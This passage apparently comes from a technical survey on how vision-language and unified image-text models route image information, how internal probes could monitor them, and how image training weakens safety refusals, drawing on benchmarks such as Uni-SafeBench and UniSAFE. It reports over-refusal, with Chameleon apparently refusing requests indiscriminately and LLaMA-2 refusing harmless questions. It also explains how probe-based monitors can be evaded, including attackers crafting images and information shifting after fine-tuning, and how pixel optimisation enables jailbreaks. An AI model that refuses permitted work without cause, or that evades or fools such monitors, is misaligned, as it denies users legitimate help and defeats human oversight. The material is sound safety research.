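Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors act together: training on image output, training from scratch, and a tokenizer that captures local appearance instead of meaning. The effects of the last two can't be separated using their six models. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on codes from such a tokenizer, while Janus and VILA-U started from a text model and read images through encoders whose features were already aligned with language.

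*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that could help because it has only one of the two properties. It extends the vocabulary of an existing text model with image codes from a tokenizer trained only to reconstruct pixels, and closes each image with an end marker. If the five-step procedure found a gate in this model, training from scratch could not be a requirement. The opposite case is also open, because Serra and colleagues did not test models trained from scratch on continuous image vectors, such as those in the Apple comparison of early and late fusion.

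The Beijing Academy had released one version of Emu3 for generating images and another for interpreting them. To get a single model that did both, Serra and colleagues trained the image-generating version further on 187,500 examples of captions, questions and instructions. Their Emu3 results come from this model, so the released chat version may behave differently. Chameleon is the only early-fusion family they tested as its developer released it.

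### Training the gate away

Further training can remove the gate. Serra and colleagues trained Chameleon and Emu3 on another 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text, so the models had to get image information from other positions. Afterwards, blocking the token reduced performance only a little, and performance with every position visible stayed about the same. Ordinary training on the same examples did not remove the gate.

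A model thus learns the gate in training, and a fairly small amount of further training can change it. A developer worried about relying on a single position can spread the information across more positions with little extra training. Anyone who monitors that position has to repeat the blocking test after every round of fine-tuning, because the information could move to other positions while the monitor still appears to work normally.

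### Reading image positions in adapter-based models

In adapter-based models, image information reaches the answer through many positions rather than through a single one. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the image vectors in LLaVA-1.5 with an average image vector. When they replaced the vectors covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of 576, the model stopped mentioning 72% of the objects it had named before. They also replaced the few vectors with unusually large values, which earlier work on image encoders had suggested might summarise the whole picture. The model then stopped mentioning only 5% of the objects, so information about objects does not have to pass through those vectors.

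Image information can be spread unevenly over many positions. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that blocking the 10% of image positions that received the most attention from the text more than halved LLaVA-1.5's score on questions about text in images. Blocking as many as 90% of the positions, starting with those that received the least attention, made little difference.

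#### Image positions as words

The logit lens, a common way to read a position, applies the model's final word-prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer. For a picture of a white plate, *Encoded but Unused* (2026) found that positions on the plate gave uninformative words in early layers and "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that this method underestimates how much is readable. They ran about 3 million image captions through the language model and stored the vectors of the words in context. To read an image position, they looked up the stored words with the most similar vectors. For example, a patch of a church tower matched "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks. Across 15 adapter-based models, this made 68% of image positions readable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and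 32% for matching against plain word embeddings.

However, the standard was generous, since GPT-5 judged a position readable if any of its five closest words related to the image, even to a different part of it. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether these readings affect the model's answers, and they left models like Chameleon to future work.

Their method works from the first layer on. This fits *Process then Retrieve* (2026), which reports that image vectors in adapter-based models change little from layer to layer while text vectors keep changing. In those models the encoder has already extracted much of the image's meaning, whereas Chameleon's backbone has to build it up itself.

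Newer adapter-based models don't all show LLaVA's steady rise in similarity. According to *Through the LENS* (2026), image and text vectors in Qwen3-VL mix early, partly separate and then mix again, probably because the model feeds image features into several early layers. An assessor therefore can't identify a model's design from its similarity curve alone.

#### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Researchers label the features by looking at what activates them, such as mentions of dogs. Labelling features for images is harder, so Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reused features that others had labelled for text. They trained a LLaVA-style connector to produce image vectors that those text features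 could describe. This roughly tripled how often the most active features matched something in the picture. They could also remove an object from the model's description, or replace it with another, by adding and subtracting features at chosen positions.

How precisely a feature points to a place in the image depends on the encoder. With CLIP and a small language model, the position where an object's feature was most active lay on that object only 20% of the time. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, the figure was 93%. The CLIP figure seems to conflict with the LLaVA-1.5 result, since that model also uses CLIP and depended heavily on the object's own positions. This may be because the two experiments used different language models, or because the position where a feature is strongest is not always the one the model relies on. A monitor that reports which part of an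 image triggered it should be tested for location accuracy before anyone relies on the locations it reports.

#### Two routes to the answer

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to image information after the image positions. Like Serra and colleagues, they swapped vectors between runs with different images, but they did so separately at the image positions, the question and the final position before the answer.

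In Qwen3-VL, the route from image to answer depended on the task. When the model named an object, information went directly from the image positions to the final position. When it judged how two objects were placed relative to each other, the information first passed through the positions of the question's words. In one test, the researchers made the image positions and the question's words carry conflicting information. On natural images, the answer followed the question's words in 91% of cases for spatial relations but only 3% for object names. The route also depended on the prompt's wording. Giving the model a list of possible answers made object naming rely more on the route through the question's words.

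This suggests that a monitor might be able to detect a weapon in a photograph at the image positions, but might be able to detect that someone is pointing it at a child only at the positions of the question's words. Salazar and colleagues used harmless shapes and everyday scenes, so this remains to be tested.

They also found that blocking one route can make the model switch to the other with little loss of accuracy. A blocking experiment can therefore show what a model can do without a route, which may differ from what it normally does. This objection doesn't undermine the main Narrow Gate result, because Chameleon still failed when the end-of-image token was blocked, even though all the ordinary image positions remained open as a fallback. The swaps, which leave every route open, pointed to the same position.

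### Reasoning through generated images

Some unified models can draw while they work on a problem, for example by tracing a path through a maze, and then use the drawing to answer. The drawings might let an observer follow the model's reasoning, much as written reasoning does. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025) sets two conditions for this: people must be able to understand each step, and the steps must affect the result.

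Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sketch, Don't Paint*, tested the second condition on ThinkMorph, a version of BAGEL trained to mix text and drawings. They kept everything before the drawing the same and removed the drawing. On maze puzzles, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 24.2%, so the model relied on the plan in the drawing. On four other tests, including jigsaws and charts, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. On a test of finding small objects in large photographs, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 64.9%, so the drawings had been misleading the model on that task.

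On one of the jigsaw tests, ThinkMorph wrote its answer before drawing in 41% of cases and almost never changed it afterwards. Those drawings illustrate an answer the model had already chosen, so they would not show an observer how it chose that answer.

Where the drawing does matter, its content becomes clear early. ThinkMorph normally refines a picture over 49 steps, but Lu and colleagues found that an 8-step sketch of a maze matched the finished picture's plan about as often as two separate finished pictures matched each other. A monitor might therefore be able to read the plan well before the picture is complete.

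Generated images can also affect an answer without improving it. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had models describe a helpful picture, generate it and then answer using both the original picture and the new one. BAGEL and Janus-Pro each did worse on eight of ten tasks than when they answered directly. In a controlled test with Qwen3-VL and a separate image generator, accuracy on small-object search was 60.2% with the written description alone and 49.7% with the generated picture added. Some answers were correct even though the generated picture was visibly wrong. *MentisOculi* (2026) likewise found that no form of visual reasoning reliably beat text alone on its multi-step puzzles.

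Training can change how much a model relies on its drawings. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) compares two versions of BAGEL trained on the same data. The ordinary version largely ignored its own drawings. The researchers trained the other version with parts of the original images hidden from the answer, so that the missing information had to come through the drawing, and this version learned to depend on it. As with Chameleon's gate, blocking one route during training led the model to use another. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) found that, in a model trained for visual reasoning, removing or corrupting intermediate images disrupted later steps more than removing intermediate text.

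An assessor should therefore not treat a readable drawing as an explanation until tests like these show that the answer depends on it, and a result on one task may not hold for another. The evidence is also of little use for judging early fusion, because ThinkMorph, BAGEL and Janus-Pro were all built from text-only language models.

### What a monitor could learn from one position

The usual tool for monitoring a model's internal vectors is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property in them. Probes can work well on text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 that detected harmful content with F1 scores between 83% and 99% on three benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful items a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The experiments covered only one model and only text.

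Chameleon's end-of-image token is a good place for a probe because an operator can check one vector instead of more than a thousand, and can do so before the model writes the first word of its answer. An operator who finds something harmful there can block or replace the vector, which has a large effect on what the model can say about the image. The vector also reflects what the backbone has taken from the image, which a separate image classifier can't show. This could matter when someone has altered an image to look innocent to people but not to the model.

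The most serious limitation is that this vector usually contains nothing about the question. *Encoded but Unused* points out that image positions can't take in text that comes after them, because attention only runs backwards. The same is true of the end-of-image token. If one user uploads a photograph of a door lock and asks who makes it, and another uploads the same photograph and asks how to break in, the end-of-image vector is identical in both cases. A probe on this vector can flag a harmful picture but not a harmful request about an ordinary one, unless the request comes before the image.

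In both Chameleon and LLaVA, the final position before the answer can draw on the image and the question. The model also starts to refuse or comply at this position. It is a better place to look for harmful intent than the end-of-image token, which is more useful as an additional check on the image.

Even for pictures, the evidence is indirect, because Serra and colleagues tested kinds of animal, captions and everyday questions, not violence, sexual content or instructions written inside an image. Written instructions are the most doubtful case. They depend on fine detail, and the question scores show that some of the information Chameleon and Emu3 use to answer questions travels by other routes. A probe could detect that an image contains a page of text but miss the content of that text.

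Probes also have weaknesses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that an alarm threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An image probe could similarly flag a harmless medical photograph or film still.

A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues could read spatial information from the part of BAGEL and Janus-Pro that interprets images. Removing it did not selectively harm spatial reasoning, but removing a single direction from the part that generates images did cause selective harm. Chameleon does use the information about animals in its end-of-image token, because swapping that token's vector changes the answer. A developer would need to repeat the swap with harmful and harmless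 images before relying on a probe of that token.

Concentrating information in one place also gives attackers a target. Serra and colleagues warn that a small manipulation of the end-of-image token could strongly change the model's output, and an attacker who knows about a probe on that token could try to craft images that evade it. Defences that act on internal vectors need testing against such attacks.

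Serra and colleagues traced information only from images to text, so none of this yet covers the pictures a model generates. When Chameleon generates a picture, the end-of-image token comes after all the image codes. A probe at that token would be too late to stop the model from producing them, but an operator could still withhold the picture.

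## Testing whether safety training survives new modalities

A chat model that refuses harmful requests often stops doing so after a developer attaches an image encoder. An image may shift the model's internal vectors away from the region where it learned to refuse, or the training that teaches the model to use images may undo its safety training.

An assessor can separate these causes with two comparisons. The first is to send one model the same request with and without an image. The weights stay the same, so any difference in its responses comes from the shift. The second is to send text-only requests to the backbone before and after image training, which isolates the overwriting because no image is present.

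### The same request with and without an image

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave LLaVA-1.5 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model did not need to answer the request. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 responded unsafely to 61.5% of the requests with the photograph and 1.9% as text alone. The rate was still 56.9% with a blank image but only 5.5% when a written caption replaced the photograph, so neither the picture's content nor the extra information explains much of the increase. The gap was smaller on a set of jailbreak prompts, at 21.5% with an image and 12.7% without.

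The researchers then looked at the vector for the last position of the input, just before the answer. Inputs with an image formed one group and text-only inputs another. To test whether this separation weakened the refusals, they moved the vectors back:

$$h^{*}=h+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $h$ is the vector for the request with its photograph, $h_{\text{text}}$ the vector for the request alone, $h_{\text{blank}}$ the vector for the request with a meaningless image, and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. Suppose $h=(5,3)$, $h_{\text{text}}=(2,1)$ and $h_{\text{blank}}=(5,1)$. With $\alpha=1$, the corrected vector is $(2,3)$. The correction removes the shift that any image would cause and keeps the photograph's own effect, which raises the second number from 1 to 3.

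A separate correction for each request lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2%, and lowered its scores on two tests of general ability by about two points each. The weights had not changed, so LLaVA must still have been able to refuse most of these requests.

The correction worked much less well on seven other test sets. When Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) applied it to a version of LLaVA-1.5 in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, the average unsafe rate fell only from 50.4% to 45.2%. On a set that hides the harmful request in the image as written text, the rate rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. This is unsurprising because the accompanying text is harmless, and moving the vectors towards those of harmless text adds nothing that would make the model refuse.

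Yang and colleagues also measured the distance between image and text vectors in a handful of adapter-based models. Models with a larger gap tended to be less safe, with a correlation of 0.71. So few models make weak evidence, but the researchers also tested the idea by changing the gap. While training LLaVA's connector, they added a penalty for the average squared distance between image vectors $v_a$ and word embeddings $t_b$ from the same example:

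$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a-t_b\rVert^2$$

Penalizing the gap between LLaVA's image and text vectors lowered its average unsafe rate from 50.4% to 44.8%. Vicuna, the text-only model inside LLaVA, gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the corresponding text requests, so the penalty recovered only a small part of the lost safety. A smaller gap may not mean greater safety in early-fusion models. Chameleon's image and text vectors are almost unrelated, yet it rarely gives an unsafe answer.

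Newer adapter-based models show more precisely what goes wrong. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, studied Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5. At each layer they computed a refusal direction from text alone:

$$d=\mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{accepted}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ is the average vector for harmful requests that the model refused and $\mu_{\text{accepted}}$ the average for harmless requests that it answered. When they strengthened this direction while the models looked at images, the models refused harmful images more often than harmless ones at most layers. A distinction learned from text therefore does apply to images.

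But the models also refused many harmless images, including 96.4% at one layer of Gemma 3. As a group, the image vectors already pointed towards refusal, whatever the images showed. When D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average vector for plain images in random colours, harmful and harmless images separated much better. In these models, the shift hides the difference between harmful and harmless images rather than simply pushing all images away from refusal.

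### The same backbone before and after image training

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna on text alone. In one test, Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of the harmful questions and LLaVA 26.5%. A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe. Retraining LLaVA without them lowered its rate only to 22.5%, still more than twice Vicuna's.

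In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 Chat, a text model with extensive safety training, the same kind of image training as LLaVA. They first filtered the training data for harmful text and images. The model's attack success rate on text-only requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, although its general language ability barely changed. Image training can therefore weaken refusals even when the data contain almost nothing harmful.

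Some of the lost refusals were unnecessary. The original LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), but it refused 19.6% after image training.

Earlier work had found that layers 6 to 14 of such models matter most for recognising harmful requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues compared the vectors in these layers before and after image training and found a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Keeping those layers' weights fixed during image training preserved more text refusals, and fixing other layers helped less. Fixing layers 6 to 14 improved safety on image requests only modestly, as one would expect if images also shift the vectors.

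How much each cause contributes varies. On plain harmful requests, Liu, Shang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 nearly always responded safely without an image, so the shift explains most of its failures there. LLaMA-2 lost many refusals on text alone, but most of the requests in that test were written to get around refusals. An assessor should run both comparisons on the model being assessed.

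### Restoring refusals

The most direct fix is to train the model to refuse harmful requests that come with images. Zong and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, with roughly 3,000 requests and suitable responses. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on it together with 5,000 ordinary examples. Training took less than an hour on two GPUs. Afterward, LLaVA answered 0.9% of harmful requests about harmless images, down from 87.5%, and 0.2% of those about harmful images, down from 72.6%. It also refused harmful requests involving privacy even when the researchers left that category out of the training data.

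Safety examples without images stopped LLaVA from answering harmful text-only requests, but it still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests about harmless images. D'Incà and colleagues found that text refusals do apply to images in newer models, but they had to strengthen the refusal direction artificially, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on safety data alone, the share of harmless but harmful-sounding questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. When they added ordinary examples to the same safety data, the share was 80.8%.

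The timing of safety training also affects the result. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on Zong's dataset, either mixed into the image training or as a separate stage afterwards. Lower is better in every column of the table.

| Version of LLaMA-2 Chat | Attack success, text requests | Attack success, image requests | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before image training | 10.4% | Not applicable | 68.0% |
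| After image training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

Mixing the examples in repaired image refusals but left most of the damage to text refusals. A separate stage repaired both but also brought back the original model's excessive caution. It lowered the average score on three image-understanding tests from 64.3% to 42.3%, mainly because one score collapsed.

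As a compromise, the researchers averaged the weights of two finished models, the safe one from the last row and another trained further on conversations about images:

$$\theta=0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+0.6\,\theta_{\text{able}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights. The merged model was about as safe as the safe model and kept most of the other model's ability with images.

They also trained a similar model on preferences between pairs of answers. With text-only preferences, attack success on image requests fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. With preferences about images, it fell to 14.0%, but the model refused 42% of the harmless questions, up from 14.4%. Like Zong's result, this suggests that the safety data need to contain images.

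Safety training can also leave out some tasks. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers requests to locate something in an image. Before safety training, the vectors for harmful requests of this kind were closer to those for harmless requests than the vectors for matching harmful questions were. In Qwen3-VL, training moved the average position along the refusal direction from 0.23 to 0.56 for harmful requests, but only from 0.15 to 0.25 for harmless ones. A test made up only of questions about images could miss this weakness.

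Too much caution is also a problem. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that safety training can suppress a correct answer about an image even when the model still has the visual evidence for it. An assessor who sees a wrong or missing answer after safety training should check whether the model has lost the information or is only suppressing it.

Refusal training for a unified model also has to cover the images it can generate. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes a test on Janus-Pro that used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The researchers first taught the model a rare expression for feet, then trained it to refuse to draw them. Only one of the resulting models ever refused a request that used the rare expression. The refusals depended on familiar words, even though Janus-Pro generates text and image codes in a single sequence.

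### What Uni-SafeBench measures

Uni-SafeBench, the benchmark Peng and colleagues built for their 16 models, has 2,939 harmful requests in six broad categories, from toxic content to privacy leaks, and covers seven tasks.

| Task | Requests | Where the harm lies |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 630 | In a text request |
| Image generation | 390 | In a text request for a picture |
| Image editing | 229 | In an instruction to alter a picture |
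| Question with harmful image and text | 455 | In both |
| Question with harmful image | 467 | In the image only |
| Question with harmful text | 454 | In the text only |
| Question with harmful combination | 314 | In neither alone, only in the two together |

For most tasks they adapted existing datasets. They wrote the image-editing requests themselves, with language models producing drafts that people then revised.

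A judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rates each response twice. For the contextual judgement, it sees the response and a summary of the user's intent, and labels the response safe, unsafe or a refusal. For the intrinsic judgement, it sees only the response and labels it safe or unsafe. Advice to open a panel and disconnect the red wire looks harmless by itself but is dangerous if the user's picture shows high-voltage equipment, so it would be rated unsafe only in the contextual judgement. A graphic description of wounds may be rated unsafe in the intrinsic judgement even if the user asked an innocent question about a medical photograph.

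A response counts as safe overall only if it passes both:

$$\text{safety rate}=\frac{\text{responses that are contextually safe or refusals, and intrinsically safe}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The judge agreed with human annotators on 94.4% of contextual and 93.7% of intrinsic judgements. Agreement was lowest, at 79.9%, for intrinsic judgements of edited images, where the harm can be hard to see without knowing the instruction. When Peng and colleagues rechecked part of the results with a much larger judge, the share of responses rated contextually unsafe rose from 23.3% to 31.2%. The scores therefore probably overstate safety somewhat, though the two judges agreed about 95% of the time on text generation.

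### Results on text and images

The table shows 11 of the 16 models. "Safety-tuned" follows Peng and colleagues' labels. Text generation is the most useful column for comparing a model with its backbone, because every model can do it and it involves no images. The last column averages over the tasks each model supports, from one task for text-only models to seven for BAGEL and Tar-7B, another unified model.

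| Model | Started from | Safety-tuned | Safety rate, text generation | Safety rate, all supported tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Text-only chat model | Yes | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 98.7% | 92.6% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 89.4% | 68.9% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 51.4% | 53.1% |
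| DeepSeek-LLM-Chat | Text-only chat model | Yes | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | DeepSeek-LLM-Base | Yes | 97.8% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | DeepSeek-LLM-Base | No | 64.8% | 61.6% |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM-Base | No | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Chameleon | From scratch | Yes | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Emu3 | From scratch | No | 17.3% | 38.8% |

BAGEL's safety rate on text requests is 46.7 points below that of the chat model it started from. Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images as input but doesn't generate them, is as safe on text requests as the chat model. This contrast is the main evidence for what Peng and colleagues call "unification-induced safety degradation".

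Tar-7B fell 32 points below its backbone, while the smaller Tar-1.5B fell only 9 points below its own.

Models that refused more often were not always safer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct explicitly refused only 27.3% of the text requests, but most of its other responses were harmless. Show-o2 refused 51.9% but was less safe overall.

Several models without safety tuning handled harmful images far worse when the accompanying text was harmless. Janus-Pro responded safely to 63.1% of questions when both the image and text were harmful, but to only 32.3% when only the image was. DeepSeek-VL-Base showed a similar drop, from 68.1% to 33.4%, although it can't generate images. The two safety-tuned models that read images through an encoder, DeepSeek-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL, did slightly better when only the image was harmful. The two kinds of question come from different datasets, but the pattern suggests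 that safety tuning with images can remove this weakness.

Safety rates varied less for image generation than for text. Emu3, Janus-Pro, JanusFlow (a relative of Janus-Pro) and Show-o2 were safe on 66% to 76% of harmful requests for pictures, while their safety rates on text ranged from 16% to 89%. The benchmark records no refusals from these models, but the judge's instructions for pictures don't include a refusal label. Models were least safe overall on image editing, where BAGEL was safe on 45.0% of requests.

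### Does unification cause the loss?

The DeepSeek models offer a useful check on the claim about unification because three of them started from the same base model, which had little or no refusal behaviour to lose. On text, Janus-Pro is 34 points less safe than DeepSeek-VL-Chat but only 1.3 points less safe than DeepSeek-VL-Base, a difference of about eight requests out of 630. Neither DeepSeek-VL model generates images, but DeepSeek-VL-Base lacks safety tuning, as Janus-Pro does, so the 34-point gap may reflect the missing safety tuning rather than unification.

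Missing safety tuning may not be the only reason for unsafe answers. On harmful questions about harmless images, Janus-Pro answered safely 46.0% of the time and DeepSeek-VL-Base 61.0%. Janus-Pro also scored higher on an ordinary test of image understanding (0.667 against 0.490), so it may have answered less safely because it was better at doing what users asked. The models differ in training data as well as in whether they generate images, so the safety gap can't be attributed to unification.

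The same confound affects the comparison between BAGEL and Qwen2.5-VL. Alibaba safety-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, whereas Peng and colleagues note that unified models generally receive no further safety tuning after unification. BAGEL did lose refusals that its starting model had, but learning to generate images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large loss. LLaMA-2 lost many of its text refusals when Lee, Kim and colleagues trained it to read images but not to generate them. Show-o2 started from the same chat model as BAGEL and learned to generate images, but lost only 8.7 points.

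On the benchmark, every model that Peng and colleagues label as safety-tuned responded safely to more than 91% of text requests, and no other open model reached 90%. The two early-fusion models, Chameleon and Emu3, have the highest and lowest overall safety rates of the 16 models, respectively, so early fusion is evidently compatible with either extreme. Peng and colleagues list "Llama-8B" as Emu3's backbone, but Emu3 was trained from scratch, so its low score can't come from losing Llama's refusal behavior.

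#### Evidence from the first word

Peng and colleagues also measured how three models begin their answers to the 630 harmful text requests. One measure was entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and BAGEL's entropy of 2.88 corresponds to about 18 equally likely tokens. The refusal margin in the table measures how far refusal tokens are ahead of the alternatives, and a negative margin means they are behind.

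| Model | Entropy | Probability of the likeliest token | Total probability of refusal tokens | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 0.971 | 0.942 | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.857 | 0.173 | −6.4 |
| BAGEL | 2.880 | 0.287 | 0.00002 | −11.9 |

Training must have changed how BAGEL and Tar-7B respond to text, since the requests they failed on here contained no images to misread.

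Peng and colleagues suggest that unification creates a conflict between precise refusals and varied output, which would spread probability more evenly across tokens. This explanation fits BAGEL better than Tar-7B, which still puts 86% of its probability on one token, though that token usually doesn't begin a refusal. They did not run the same measurement on an adapter-based model without safety tuning, so their figures don't establish that unification caused the weaker refusals.

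In their appendix, Peng and colleagues use "unification" for the whole process, including changes to the architecture, data and training objective, and don't attribute weak refusals to any one of these changes. An assessor can reasonably conclude that the process often leaves a model with weak refusals, but not that a model must be less safe because it both interprets and generates images.

### When a safe score comes from refusing too much

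Chameleon has the highest overall safety rate in the benchmark (99.3%) but the lowest usefulness score on image questions (0.245), measured as accuracy on MMBench, an ordinary test of image understanding. Peng and colleagues attribute this combination to the model refusing requests indiscriminately.

This is an inference, because the study didn't count refusals of harmless requests, and a weak model could also score 0.245. But the results for requests that are harmful only when the image and text are combined support it. Chameleon refused 93.0% of these, compared with 0.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5. Recognising the harm requires understanding how the picture changes the meaning of the words. Given its MMBench score, Chameleon is unlikely to have understood this better than the other models, and more likely refuses most requests of this kind.

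The problem seems specific to images. Chameleon scored 0.508 on a text test of general knowledge, close to DeepSeek-LLM-Chat's 0.515. It can also interpret at least some pictures, since it scored much better on Serra and colleagues' everyday image questions, though those used different prompts.

Chameleon's result therefore provides little evidence about whether early fusion helps a model recognise harm. An assessor could test this by pairing each harmful image request with a harmless one that looks similar, and counting refusals of both. If a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests, refusing only 5% of the harmless ones would show that it can tell them apart, whereas refusing 95% of those too would show that it isn't doing so.

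### A second benchmark with subtler requests

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference between BAGEL and Qwen2.5-VL. Their benchmark also covers image output, but only its text results are relevant to inherited refusals. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Text request | Request with an image | Harm from image and text together |
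|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 54.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.7% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

BAGEL is only 5.8 points worse on text requests and slightly better on the other two tasks. In Uni-SafeBench, however, Qwen2.5-VL responded safely to 98.7% of text requests, compared with 51.4% for BAGEL.

The wording of the requests probably accounts for much of this. Peng and colleagues took their text requests from an extended version of AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions. Lee, Cho and colleagues placed each harmful element in a natural context so that a simple filter would be less likely to reject it. Qwen2.5-VL's safety tuning appears to cover open requests for harm much better than disguised ones. The two benchmarks also use different judges (UniSAFE averages the verdicts of three models), so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

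UniSAFE also shows how easily a difference in ability can be mistaken for an effect of design. Attack success on text requests rose from 15.5% for Show-o to 54.1% for its successor, Show-o2, although both are unified models. Lee, Cho and colleagues partly attribute the increase to the change of backbone from Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 to Qwen2.5. Across Show-o, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and another unified model, attack success on text output rose with scores on a general test of multimodal knowledge (correlation 0.96). Four models is a very small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if weak models look safe because they fail to do what they are asked.

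A more capable model isn't necessarily less safe. GPT-5, tested with any filters OpenAI had in place, had an attack success rate of 6.2% on the text requests. Comparisons between designs still need to use models of similar ability.

### A comparison that would separate design from training

None of these studies compares an early-fusion model with an adapter-based one after the same training. Such an experiment would separately vary two things that usually change together: whether images pass through a separately pretrained encoder, and whether the backbone starts as a text-only model. The four resulting models should have the same size and be trained on the same text and images in total, including any text used to train a backbone before images were added.

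The experimenter would then make three copies of each model. One would get no safety tuning, one would get refusal examples in text only, and one would get the same examples plus versions with images. The experimenter would test each copy on the same harmful requests as plain text, with an irrelevant image, and with the harmful part moved into the image. Each copy would also get matching harmless requests and a test of general ability.

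The copies with text-only safety tuning would show how well refusals carry over. For each design, let the transfer loss be

$$G=R_{\text{text}}-R_{\text{image}}$$

where $R_{\text{text}}$ is the refusal rate for harmful requests in text and $R_{\text{image}}$ the rate for the same requests with the harm in an image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adapter-based model refuses 95% and 60%, and the early-fusion model 90% and 70%. The losses are 35 and 20 points, so refusals carried over better in the early-fusion model by 15 points, even though it refused less often on text. If both designs became equally safe once the tuning included images, a developer could close the gap with better data instead of a different architecture.

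Testing the claim about unification requires a different pair of models. An experimenter could train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to interpret the same images, but train only one to generate images. If both lost the same share of their refusals, image training in general would be responsible. If the copy that generates images lost more, learning to generate them would be at least part of the cause. The test should include both blunt requests like those in Uni-SafeBench and disguised ones like those in UniSAFE, since a model can handle one kind safely but not the other.

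One training run per model would not be enough. *Modal Aphasia* notes that refusal rates varied considerably between runs of the same safety training on Janus-Pro, so a difference between two models trained once each could be due to chance.

Training four matched models from scratch is expensive, but a small team could run a partial test. Fine-tuning on Zong's safety data restored LLaVA's refusals in under an hour, and the weights of BAGEL, Janus-Pro and Emu3 are public. Giving all three the same tuning would show whether their low scores come mostly from the lack of it. Emu3 would be the most informative because it is the only early-fusion model of the three.

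## Testing attacks carried by images

The refusal benchmarks mostly contain requests that an ordinary user could type or upload, but an attacker can put far more effort into the image. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute pixel values that push the model towards a harmful answer, whatever the picture looks like to a person. Other attacks don't require the weights, such as combining an innocent picture with innocent words that are harmful only together. The model's design matters most for attacks that compute pixel values, because rounding images to codes interferes with that computation.

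### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

Attacks are difficult to compute in text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. An attacker can use gradients to find replacements that might help, but still has to try many of them. An image for LLaVA-1.5 contains about 339,000 colour values, and each can be changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the model shows how a small change to each value would affect the probability of a chosen answer. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the process to training, except that the attacker adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

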